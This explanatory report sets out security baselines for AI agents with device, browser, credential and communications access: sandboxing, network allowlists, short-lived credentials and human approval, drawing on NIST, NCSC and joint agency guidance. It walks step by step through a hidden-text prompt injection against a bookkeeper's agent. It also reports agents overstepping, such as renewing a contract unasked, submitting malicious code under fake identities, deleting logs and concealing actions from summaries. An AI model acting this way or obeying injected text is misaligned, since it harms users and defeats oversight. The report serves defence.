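# Minimum security standards for AI agents with access to devices, browsers, credentials and communications

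## What these agents can reach and what a minimum standard is

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files, browsing the web, filling in forms or sending messages. A chatbot, by contrast, returns text and leaves a person to act on it. Governments, standards bodies and developers now propose a security baseline for agents. Its four core controls are sandboxed execution, encryption of stored data, network isolation, and human approval before high-impact actions.

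The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for industry and government, asked the public for advice on securing AI agents in January 2026. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for a range of actions. This software, also called a harness, passes instructions to the model, runs the actions the model requests and returns the results. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns that a harness does not isolate anything by itself. If it runs on a laptop under the owner's account, a command from the agent has the same powers as one the owner types.

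### Four kinds of access

An agent with access to a device can read and change files and run programs. Browser access lets it operate websites, including those where the user is already signed in. A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, an API key (a secret string that one program presents to another) or a signed-in browser session. Access to communications lets the agent write to other people in the user's name.

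In practice, one kind of access often gives an agent another. Browsers and programming tools keep keys and session files on the disk, so an agent that can read the whole disk can often read credentials too. An agent that can read a mailbox can also get into other accounts, because many websites send password-reset links by email.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent should treat as data but follows as an instruction. It works because a language model receives instructions and data in the same input. Before each step, the harness combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the record of earlier actions and the last tool's output into one sequence of text, and the model computes a continuation of the whole sequence. Markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give the developer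 and the user more weight than a tool's output. Models trained this way tend to do so, but the training doesn't guarantee it. A database program can send a query and a customer's data separately so that the database never executes the data, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

A filter cannot strip out everything that reads like an order, because legitimate content contains orders too. An invoice asks the reader to send a particular sum to a particular account by a particular date, and paying it is the agent's job. Button labels and help text on web pages are also phrased as commands. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models could pick out pages that contained an injection. The highest-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. Two small detectors that the researchers trained for the purpose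 made fewer such mistakes. The paper also found that some models can recognise an injection when asked to look for one, but still follow the same injection during a task.

### An attack on a bookkeeper's agent

A bookkeeper for several small firms might run an agent on a laptop. The browser is signed in to webmail and a bank, and the clients' files are in a local folder. Every morning the bookkeeper asks the agent to read the new mail, file the invoices and pay those that are due.

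One of today's emails looks ordinary, but it contains an invoice for 900 euros from a supplier that does not exist. Under the signature, white text on a white background instructs AI assistants to forward a client's latest tax file to an outside address, pay the invoice today and leave both actions out of the daily summary. Suppose nobody has put any controls in place and the bank requires no further confirmation.

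1. The bookkeeper types the usual request. The harness sends it to the model together with a list of the available tools.
2. The model requests the new messages. The harness fetches all twelve and adds their text to the sequence. The white letters are invisible on a screen, but in the sequence they are text like any other.
3. The model continues with a request to search the disk for the tax file. The harness runs the search, because the agent works under the bookkeeper's account and that account may read the folder.
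4. The model requests an email with the file attached. The mail service accepts it from a signed-in session and delivers it. Nobody can call the file back.
5. The model opens the bank's page, enters the attacker's account number and 900 euros, and confirms. For the bank this is a valid session on the usual laptop.
6. The model pays the genuine invoices and writes its summary: twelve messages read, three invoices paid.

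The attacker guessed no password and exploited no bug in the mail service or the bank. The silence at the end is also realistic. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a fake marketing email makes an assistant mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user sees a normal list of urgent mail.

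The theft of the tax file requires three things at once: private data, untrusted content and an outgoing channel. An agent that reads strangers' mail but has no client files has nothing to leak. If it has the files but reads only the bookkeeper's own notes, an outsider has no way in. If it has the files and reads the mail but cannot send anything out, it cannot leak the files even after a successful injection. Outgoing channels are easy to overlook. Even opening a web address can send stolen text to an attacker's server if the address contains that text. The false payment requires only untrusted content and the power to pay.

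OpenAI's guide defines an agent's reach as the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. Its blast radius is the harm it can still do once all enforced controls are in place. The guide also defines a "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before an independent person or system has to decide. With no controls, the blast radius of the bookkeeper's agent is as wide as its reach and includes every client's file, the whole mailbox and the balance of the account. If the bank lets the agent prepare transfers but lets only the bookkeeper release them, the 900 euros stay in the account, though the tax file still gets out. OpenAI makes a similar point about an agent that drafts replies to customers. Approving the outgoing message does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or close other permitted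 paths.

Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, means giving a program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. NIST lists it among the ordinary cybersecurity practices that organisations already apply to their agents. The bookkeeper's agent would have access to the invoice folder but not the rest of the disk, and to the bank only while it prepares payments. This is less convenient, because every new kind of errand requires a new grant of access.

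### How often injection succeeds

Developers have made real progress in training models not to follow injected text, but the evidence so far is that this training is not enough. If it worked every time, the attack on the bookkeeper would end at step 2, and the case for outside controls would be much weaker.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a three-week public competition in late 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis method. According to Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Every model failed at least once. CAISI's *Insights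 into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same outcome in rounder numbers.

Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, attackers found a working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers were not running out of ideas. One template, which presents the situation to the agent as a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

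Attackers in the competition could read the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to trigger, unlike a stranger writing to the bookkeeper. The researchers therefore treat the rates they measured as an upper bound for a one-step attack, but note that an agent may process thousands of outside texts a day.

Those models are a generation old, and scores have improved since. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by the news site The Decoder, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and the attack success rate on Gray Swan's test was 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the previous Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker the company uses to harden its models, calls the commonly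 used robustness tests saturated.

A model may block nearly every attack in a security test only because the attacks are old. By mid-2025, for example, the fixed attacks in the early benchmarks no longer worked on leading models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) then let the attacker revise each attack text after a failure, and the success rate against twelve published defences rose from almost zero to over 90%.

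*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on current models in November 2026. In each of its 100 scenarios, an agent is finishing a harmless job, such as booking a tutoring session, and the last tool result contains an injection. The attack succeeds if the agent then calls an unrelated tool with almost exactly the arguments the attacker wanted, for example to log a particular blood pressure. Sixteen attacking agents in eight teams share notes and a ranking of the best texts so far, and together they have at most 320 tries per scenario. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every attempt in 66 of the 100 scenarios. The other six, three smaller Gemini models and three open-weight ones, did so in 1 to 10 scenarios each.

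The attacker's strength mattered as much as the defender's. With a limit of 150 tries, three weaker Gemini models did not break Argon in any scenario. When Argon played the attacker, it succeeded in 13 scenarios. A model's robustness score therefore depends partly on the attacker used to test it, and attackers get better models at the same time as defenders do.

The goals in this study were deliberately harmless, and a model that logs a stray blood pressure reading might still refuse to send out a client's taxes, so the results do not imply that a third of tax files would leave the laptop. The researchers also switched off the filters that Google places around its models, and tested no model from Anthropic or OpenAI. They conclude that defences should not rely on hardening the model alone, which seems to be about as much as the data support.

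Two other studies from the autumn of 2026 come closer to the bookkeeper's situation. Chen and colleagues built 32,187 test pages around injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live websites. Copied word for word, the injections worked on a few percent of tasks. After an automated attacker rewrote them in response to the target agent's behaviour, they worked 79% of the time on average. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares injections whose goal is unrelated to the agent's task with injections that aim for a slightly wrong version of it. On a common benchmark, within three tries, the first kind succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 2.3% of the time and the second kind 32.4%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 1.5% and 7.5%. When the second kind aimed for a harmful outcome and not merely an incorrect one, its success rate fell to 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.8% for Claude Opus 5. A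 false invoice is an injection of the second kind, because paying invoices is the agent's job.

Repeated tries also help the attacker. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of n tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.5%, two hundred emails give a 63% chance. Real tries are not independent, because in some situations almost every attack fails. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's measurements for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model since surpassed by newer ones. When it operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one try and 78.6% of the time within 200. If the tries had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% within ten. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed. So the setting in which an agent works, which its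 owner controls, can matter more than the choice of model.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

An agent can threaten security without any outsider being involved. NIST distinguishes between attacks through hostile data, backdoors deliberately planted in a model, and uncompromised models whose own behaviour threatens security. OpenAI illustrates the last risk with an invoice agent that notices a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and renews it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, but renewal means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports a far more serious case, in which an Anthropic model used fake identities to submit malicious code during a British government evaluation.

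The distinction affects the choice of controls. A perfect detector of injected text would not stop the unwanted renewal, because that case involves none. A limit on what the agent can sign or pay works in both cases, regardless of why the agent tried. But an agent bent on finishing its task may also look for ways around the limit, so a control has to hold against the agent as well as against strangers.

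### What a minimum standard is

A minimum standard is a set of requirements that every covered agent has to meet, however capable or well-trained its model is. It differs from best practice, which describes what a careful organisation would do with time and money to spare. Meeting the standard does not guarantee safety. A useful way to judge a standard is by how much damage an agent that meets it can still do when its model fails.

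Rule-makers can write such a floor as prescriptive or outcome-based requirements. A prescriptive requirement specifies the control. For example, the bookkeeper's agent must run in a sandbox and may connect only to the mail service and the bank. An inspector can check that in an afternoon, but the rule may age badly, and a firm can comply with its wording while leaving related weaknesses unfixed. An outcome-based requirement specifies the result and lets the firm choose the means. For example, no text in an incoming email may cause client files to reach a stranger. Such a rule still applies when technology changes, but somebody has to test whether the agent meets it, and the injection results show how much the finding depends on the tester. An agent that withstands last year's attacks may fail against this year's, or against the same attacks if the attacker gets 320 tries instead of 15. To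 mean much, an outcome-based rule on injection would have to specify the strength of the attacker and the number of attempts, and somebody would have to keep both up to date.

Risk-tiered rules become stricter as the possible harm grows. An agent that only summarises public web pages might need very few controls, while one that can make payments or delete data might need every control available. Within each tier, the rules can still specify either the controls to use or the results to achieve. Deciding which tier an agent belongs in is difficult, but its blast radius is a better guide than its product label, since owners can connect two copies of the same assistant to entirely different systems. OpenAI's guide likewise advises companies to apply stronger controls as the potential impact rises.

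A minimum standard can be voluntary guidance, a contractual requirement or a legal requirement. Voluntary guidance binds nobody, though buyers and insurers may come to expect it. A contractual requirement binds whoever wants to do business with the party that imposes it, and the penalty is usually money or the loss of the contract. A legal requirement applies whether or not the company agrees, and a public authority enforces it. A technical standard that began as advice can become binding when a statute or contract refers to it. Most official work on agents is still voluntary, including the lists of controls that national cyber agencies have issued. Even the vocabulary is not settled. NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December.

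Of the four controls, sandboxed execution runs an agent's programs in an environment that restricts which files, processes and network addresses they can reach. Encryption at rest makes stored data unreadable without a key. Network isolation limits the agent's connections to a list of allowed destinations or blocks outside connections entirely. Human approval requires a person to accept each high-impact action, such as paying, deleting, publishing or sending data out, before the agent takes it.

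## What six national cyber agencies ask for

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries published joint advice for organisations that build or use AI agents. NCSC-NZ's announcement, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), lists the co-authors: the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the UK. The advice itself, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, is for government, critical infrastructure and industry.

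Its main recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Before handing a repetitive process to an agent, organisations should consider whether they could shorten or drop it. The bookkeeper's agent would not meet these limits, because clients' tax files are sensitive and few people would call unattended access to a bank account low-risk.

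The agencies do not keep to this limit throughout. They open by noting that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence, and they later explain how to handle "high stakes" actions. This guidance is compatible with the limit if the limit covers the tasks an organisation assigns and the other controls catch an agent that goes beyond them. The agencies also ask for mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from taking on riskier work by itself. They may also have expected many readers to exceed the limit.

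### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five classes (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, accountability) and illustrate each with an invented case.

Privilege risks come from excess access. In the agencies' example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent taking these actions. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. The attack on the bookkeeper works the same way, since the stranger who wrote the email needed the agent's access to open the tax file.

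Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up a system. In the second example, a customer support agent checks its permissions once, at start-up, and keeps using the stored result. An attacker who controls a third-party scheduling component can therefore use account functions that should have required a new check for every request. The agent is not isolated from those that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to them.

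Behaviour risks include misread instructions, deception and shortcuts that meet a goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates, because updates require reboots. In the agencies' longer example, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent can write to the whole file system, so it deletes the logs, even though the insider is not in the IT group with authority over them. This is as much a privilege problem as a behaviour problem, and the risk classes overlap a good deal in practice.

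Structural risks arise from the connections between agents and tools. For example, one agent passes false output to another, which accepts it as true. Accountability risks appear after something goes wrong. If several agents contributed to a wrong payment and each kept its own partial log, the organisation may be unable to establish which of them caused the error.

### The joint recommendations under the four controls

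The agencies list more than a hundred recommended practices by stage, from design to operation, without ranking them. These practices cover the four controls unevenly.

The agencies' wording on sandboxing is fairly loose. They recommend isolation "where possible", so that one agent's failure does not spread. High-risk agents should have separate domains, and agents should run in enclaves (closed-off parts of a system) from which they cannot write to the logs. The restriction on logs would have mattered to the bookkeeper, whose agent left the theft out of its own summary, because only a record the agent could not alter would have shown it. The agencies mention sandboxes themselves mainly as places to test an agent before release and as one way to restrict a new agent during its first phase of use. However, Appendix A, a list of things to have in place before introducing agents, asks for infrastructure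 in "a secure, sandboxed environment".

The same line of the appendix mentions encryption but does not specify which data to encrypt or who should hold the key. Elsewhere the agencies recommend cryptography for other purposes, such as proving an agent's identity to a service or showing that nobody has altered its code, neither of which makes the files on a stolen laptop unreadable. Appendix A is much more specific about credentials. The agencies say organisations should replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, limit each grant to exact resources, operations and times, and revoke extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends.

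For agents, this emphasis on credentials over encryption is probably right. *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the accountancy body ICAEW, describes a breach at Beacon, whose software holds supporter and donor records for more than 1,000 charities and other organisations. Beacon had encrypted the data, but the intruder got in with compromised credentials and may have been able to decrypt the records before copying them. ICAEW does not connect the breach with AI agents, but an agent working under its owner's account is in a similar position to that intruder, because the system decrypts the files for whoever is using the account.

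The agencies recommend network segmentation, which divides a network into parts and controls the traffic between them, and an allowlist of approved tools. They also list network egress, meaning traffic that leaves the organisation's network, among the actions that a person should review or approve. Read literally, that would be unworkable for most agents. An agent whose model runs at an outside provider sends data out at every step, so a bookkeeper whose agent files invoices would have to approve connections before it could file the first one. An organisation therefore has to decide in advance which destinations need no approval, which amounts to writing an allowlist.

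The agencies are most specific about human approval. Their examples of actions where an error could do serious harm are egress, system resets and the deletion of critical records. They want requests to delete logs quarantined until a person has reviewed and approved them. To find other high-risk actions, organisations should rate everything the agent can do by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies accept approval by several AI agents for moderate-stakes actions, but for high-stakes actions they also want a person's approval.

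Agreement among agents may be less reliable than it appears. In the Gray Swan competition, many attacks that worked on the most robust model also worked on the others, so a text that misleads one agent has a fair chance of misleading another agent that reads it.

The agencies also say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. An agent that decides for itself whether to ask is only as reliable as its model. For instance, whoever hid the text in the bookkeeper's email could have written that the bookkeeper had already approved the payment. If the bank requires the bookkeeper to confirm every transfer, the payment can't go through without that confirmation, even if the agent accepts the false claim.

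### The NCSC's interim advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) promoted the joint guidance in May with its own blog post. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* quotes the NCSC as saying that, to deploy an agent, an organisation must be able to understand, monitor and contain what it does. On 20 August the NCSC published a second, more technical post in response to several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, according to Mascellino (2026) in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC said formal guidance would replace this interim advice, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

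The August advice on sandboxing is firmer than the May guidance. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants agents to run in a sandbox always, not just where possible, and wants the sandbox to control which local and network resources they can communicate with. Network access should be off by default where possible, with an allowlist for the connections the task requires. The NCSC considers a disconnected environment, with all tools and information downloaded beforehand, the most robust choice for particularly high-risk work.

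The NCSC warns that an agent may find and exploit a weakness in its sandbox, and recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. Mascellino adds that organisations should, where possible, separate the environment where the agent acts from its supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model. A break-in at one of these then does not automatically give access to the others.

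Instructions to the agent are also a control, though a weak one. Organisations should write down what the agent is for, which "red lines" it must not cross and when it must stop and ask. When the record of a long task exceeds the amount of text the model can take in, the harness may compress the older part, which can drop a prohibition given in the first message. The NCSC suggests repeating critical constraints and warns against relying on prompts alone. It also warns against relying solely on the safeguards built into models, which is consistent with the injection results in the previous section.

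Each agent should have its own identity, separate from any person's, and only the permissions its task requires. Its credentials should be as short-lived as is practical. The NCSC counts all of an agent's credentials as part of the blast radius, including API keys, signed-in sessions, OAuth grants (permissions for one service to act in another on a user's behalf) and SSH keys (which open connections to other computers). It also suggests using a proxy that adds a credential to the agent's request, so that the agent never receives the credential.

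A separate identity for the bookkeeper's agent might consist of a bank login that can prepare payments but not release them, and a mail login that can open only the invoice folder. The bank's records would then show which transfers the agent had entered, and the bank could block the agent without locking out the bookkeeper. This works only if the bank and the mail service offer such logins.

Finally, an organisation must be able to "pull the plug" at once. Closing the program may not be enough, because an agent may have started other programs or, as the joint guidance notes, further agents, which can keep running after the first one stops. The NCSC therefore wants operators to be able to cut the agent's network access and its link to the model. Without the model, no agent can choose a next step, although a script that is already running will continue until somebody stops it. If the model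 runs inside the sandbox, the operator must be able to shut down the sandbox itself, because there is no outside link to cut.

Stopping an agent also requires somebody to notice that something is wrong. The NCSC asks for near real-time access to the agent's transcripts and the sandbox's records, such as proxy activity and network traffic, and for tamper-proof logs where feasible. It also encourages organisations to make their agents recognisable to outsiders, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can look up. This mostly helps third parties identify whose agent is probing their website.

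### People in, on and out of the loop

The NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs, and how much risk they will accept, before they choose any of these controls. It distinguishes three levels of human oversight. A human in the loop approves actions before the agent takes them, a human on the loop monitors the agent and can intervene, and with a human out of the loop, the agent works without human review.

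The bookkeeper is out of the loop, because the agent writes the daily summary and it arrives after the money has gone. Putting the bookkeeper on the loop, to monitor the agent as it works, would be of limited help. An agent can send an email in about a second, and the joint guidance warns that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. Monitoring suits work such as relabelling thousands of records, where harm builds up slowly and somebody can undo the early mistakes. For payments and outgoing client files, only approval in advance comes in time to prevent harm.

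Approving the agent's actions in advance takes attention, which the bookkeeper bought the agent to save. The NCSC nevertheless recommends human oversight together with technically enforced controls for higher-risk uses, and says that named people or groups should be responsible for what the agent does. One of its easier suggestions is to run the first experiments during office hours, when people are around to step in, and to allow night and weekend work once the controls have proved effective.

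### The scales for network restriction and compute isolation

The NCSC grades network restriction on a four-level scale. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) sets out the scale in full. The table applies each level to the bookkeeper's agent.

| Level | What the agent can reach | What this means for the bookkeeper's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | This is its present position. It reads mail, pays invoices and can contact any address. |
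| 2 | An approved list of destinations | It can reach the mail service, the bank and the model provider, but not an attacker's website. |
| 3 | Only the AI model's own service | It can sort invoices that the bookkeeper has downloaded. It cannot fetch mail or pay. |
| 4 | Nothing outside the sandbox, which also contains the model | It does the same work as at level 3, and no client data goes to a model provider. |

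Moving from level 1 to level 2 stops the agent from leaking text through a web address, because the attacker's server is not on the approved list. Heaton argues that such a list closes the leak route for agents that only read, but this is true only if the list excludes services that will pass data on to strangers, such as email. At level 2 the agent would still send out the tax file as an attachment and the 900 euros through the bank, since it needs both services for its job.

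The NCSC has a partial answer for cases where an allowlist gives too little control. It suggests a proxy that can interpret the service's traffic and hold any communication outside agreed limits until a person approves it. Such a proxy might let the bookkeeper's agent fetch mail freely but hold any message that sends an attachment to an unfamiliar address. It would have to inspect encrypted traffic, and somebody would have to write its rules and keep them current. A large company can manage that, but a bookkeeper working alone would probably need the mail service or the agent's vendor to provide the proxy.

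Levels 3 and 4 prevent both losses by taking much of the job away from the agent. The bookkeeper has to download the mail and enter the payments, which in effect puts a human back in the loop. The false invoice would still be among the downloaded files, and the bookkeeper might pay it.

Level 4 also requires a model that the owner can run, which usually means an open-weight one, and such models may be easier to deceive. The three open-weight models that Kurakin and colleagues tested resisted attacks in far fewer scenarios than Gemini 4 Argon. This matters less for an agent with no outside connection, because an injection can do little more than spoil the work in the sandbox. It would matter again as soon as the owner added a connection for convenience.

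The NCSC has a similar scale for compute isolation, which is how far the agent's programs are separated from other work. According to Turner, an agent at the lowest level runs alongside other workloads with no isolation, and an agent at the highest level runs on dedicated hardware. Common arrangements between those extremes include containers, which separate programs but share the core of one operating system, and virtual machines, which share hardware but each run their own operating system.

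The bookkeeper's agent is at the bottom of this scale as well. It runs on the same laptop and under the same account as everything else, so its search of the disk found the tax file. Moving it to a second computer that held only the agent and the invoice folder would put it at or near the top, and the same search would not find the tax file.

But separate hardware would not protect anything the agent reaches through a login. The agent can still read any tax returns that clients have emailed, and it can still pay the false invoice. An agent can therefore score well on both scales and still have far too much access through its credentials. According to Heaton, the NCSC wants organisations to set boundaries in five areas: where the code runs, the network, the machine, the agent's credentials and the data it can access.

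### What the documents leave open

Neither document sets a minimum standard that somebody could check. The agencies don't define a low-risk task, say how long a short-lived credential can last, or set an amount above which a payment needs approval. Turner and Heaton report no rule linking types of task to levels on the NCSC's scales. Two firms could follow the advice in good faith, with one letting its agent pay up to 50 euros without approval and the other up to 50,000.

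The joint guidance recommends adversarial testing, penetration tests and regular outside reviews, but it sets no test of compliance and names no assessor or pass mark. There is no penalty for ignoring it. A disclaimer describes the material as general and not legal advice, and the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it. The European AI security standard EN 304 223 appears only in the list of further reading.

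Consumers get little attention. The joint guidance is written for developers, vendors and operators, and ICAEW describes the audience of the August post as system designers and operators in businesses of all sizes and in public bodies. This leaves out people who install an assistant at home. A self-employed bookkeeper may just about count as a small organisation, but has no security team, no registry of agents and nobody else to name as responsible.

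The vendor's choice of default settings could reach such users. The six agencies ask for defaults that make an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Heaton turns the NCSC's advice into good questions that vendors are not required to answer, such as which network level the product runs at, whose identity the agent uses and how the customer can switch it off.

Later Australian publications have not filled these gaps. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to isolate agents and to increase their autonomy only as confidence in them grows. Its *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, covers testing models and agents for cyber security work, including tests with the usual safeguards reduced or switched off. It tells operators to rehearse emergency shutdowns and to use credentials they can revoke quickly. It explicitly excludes the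 production environments where agents do their everyday work.

The agencies stay flexible because practice and evidence are still changing. The NCSC expects effective practices to change as the technology matures. The six agencies say that existing evaluations capture only part of real working conditions, and that small changes in wording can alter the results. They say these gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Until methods and standards mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

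This is a good argument against setting a pass mark for resistance to injection, since the results depend so much on the attacker, but a weaker one against firm rules on the controls outside the model. An inspector can already check whether an agent has its own login, whether a connection to an unlisted address fails and whether the operator can cut the agent off within a minute. The agencies themselves describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems, to which established security principles apply. Prescribing what belongs on each allowlist would be harder, because that depends on the job, and the bookkeeper's list has to include a mail service that delivers to anyone.

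## The US consultation: binding minimum or voluntary guidance

CAISI, the NIST centre that requested advice on securing agents in January, accepted comments until 9 March 2026. NIST cannot impose rules on companies, so CAISI sought material for guidelines and best practices. The request covered agents whose actions leave lasting changes outside the agent, such as the bookkeeper's agent when it sends an email or makes a payment.

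The questions touched on three of the four core controls. CAISI asked what technical means organisations could use to constrain an agent's environment and how well an agent's actions can be undone. It gave network access permissions and approvals for consequential actions as examples of human oversight. It did not ask about encrypting stored data or whether any control should be compulsory, though many respondents gave their views on compulsion.

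### What most respondents agreed on

CAISI published its own analysis in May as NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to the analysis, respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Their proposals for government included guidance on implementation, help with sharing information and the promotion of standards.

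Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, surveyed more than 80 substantive filings for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents and not build a separate one. Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi all took this view. The most repeated specific requests were:

- a version of NIST's existing security controls written for agents
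- an enforcement layer that applies fixed rules
- a separate identity for each agent, with narrow credentials
- least privilege for tools, APIs and code execution
- monitoring while the agent runs, with a way to roll back its actions
- human oversight that becomes stricter as the stakes rise
- standard methods of evaluation

Most of these also appear in the advice the six cyber agencies published in May. The enforcement layer would be outside the model, like a payment service that refuses every transfer to an account the bookkeeper has not confirmed.

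Some filings described gaps that only agents create. Docusign, the e-signature company, cited a $1 million renewal that goes through without a checkpoint. Anthropic and Microsoft both said that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The bookkeeper's case shows the difficulty, since nobody broke in and every login was genuine.

### Five filings on the controls

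Two of the filings that argue for minimum requirements come from policy organisations. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, submitted *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from advanced AI, submitted *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026).

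Two industry bodies prefer guidance: TechNet (2026), which represents technology company executives, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit supported by leading AI developers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) address a different problem, agents that fail without any attacker, in *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*.

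| Filing | Sandboxing | Outgoing connections | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siskind and colleagues | "operational containment", without further detail | Nothing specific | Nothing on individual actions. An item headed "Humans in the loop" concerns expert staff and a task force across agencies. |
| Mallah | Sandboxing should "treat each tool integration as a distinct privilege" | Network segmentation should "limit agent traffic to explicitly authorized endpoints" | "explicit human-in-the-loop authorization for irreversible or externally-facing actions" |
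| TechNet | "sandboxing", in a list of controls that organisations should implement | "network segmentation", in the same list | "meaningful human oversight", with no list of actions that need approval |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nothing specific, though "conventional controls can govern the environments in which agents operate" | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Reliability thresholds "to move agents from sandboxed testing to production" | Nothing specific | A safeguard in settings where a person "reviews and approves the agent's output" |

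None of the five respondents asks for encryption of stored data, and only Mallah explicitly addresses all three of the other controls. TechNet, which opposes prescriptive mandates, recommends sandboxing and network segmentation more plainly than Siskind and colleagues, who want procurement rules to mandate a minimum. The respondents therefore disagree less about which controls make sense than about who should choose them and whether they should be mandatory.

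### The case for a binding minimum

Siskind and colleagues start from the premise that existing standards do not fit agents. NIST wrote its main engineering standards for software that does exactly what its programmers specified. In their reading, one of these standards has no mechanism for controlling what an agent may do when it uses an outside tool. Another has an extension for generative AI that covers developing the model but not operating an agent built on it.

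Siskind and colleagues then argue that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which someone allowed the agent to do something it should never have been able to do. They propose working backwards from the worst outcome. Idaho National Laboratory developed a method of this kind for industrial systems, in which engineers identify unacceptable outcomes, trace every path that leads to them and redesign the system to close those paths. For the bookkeeper, one such outcome is a payment to a stranger. A bank login that cannot release transfers would prevent it. Siskind and colleagues concede that the method suits clearly defined scenarios and needs monitoring and human oversight for the rest.

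Their "minimum engineering requirements" would cover what an agent may do, how it calls tools, and how its operators change and contain it. "Federal procurement requirements should mandate compliance with these updated standards," they write. This would bind agencies and the companies that sell to them, but not a bookkeeper who buys an assistant privately. They also want agencies to test agents before first use and after significant updates.

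Mallah argues more from incentives. Organisations have reasons not to disclose their failures, so voluntary reporting gives the government an incomplete picture. He therefore wants incident reporting to be mandatory above a certain capability or scale. He considers a developer's own assessment insufficient because the developer has a commercial interest in the result. He also proposes minimum requirements in federal procurement, but expects more from clear legal liability, because he thinks organisations will adopt security practices once they know that failure exposes them to legal claims.

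Mallah is stricter than the six cyber agencies about letting AI models supervise each other. The agencies accept approval by several AI agents for moderate-stakes actions, while he allows one model to supervise another only as a supplement, since whatever deceives the first may deceive the second. His concern fits the finding that many successful injections transfer between models. He thinks fixed controls outside the model should come first, because they do not reason and so cannot be persuaded.

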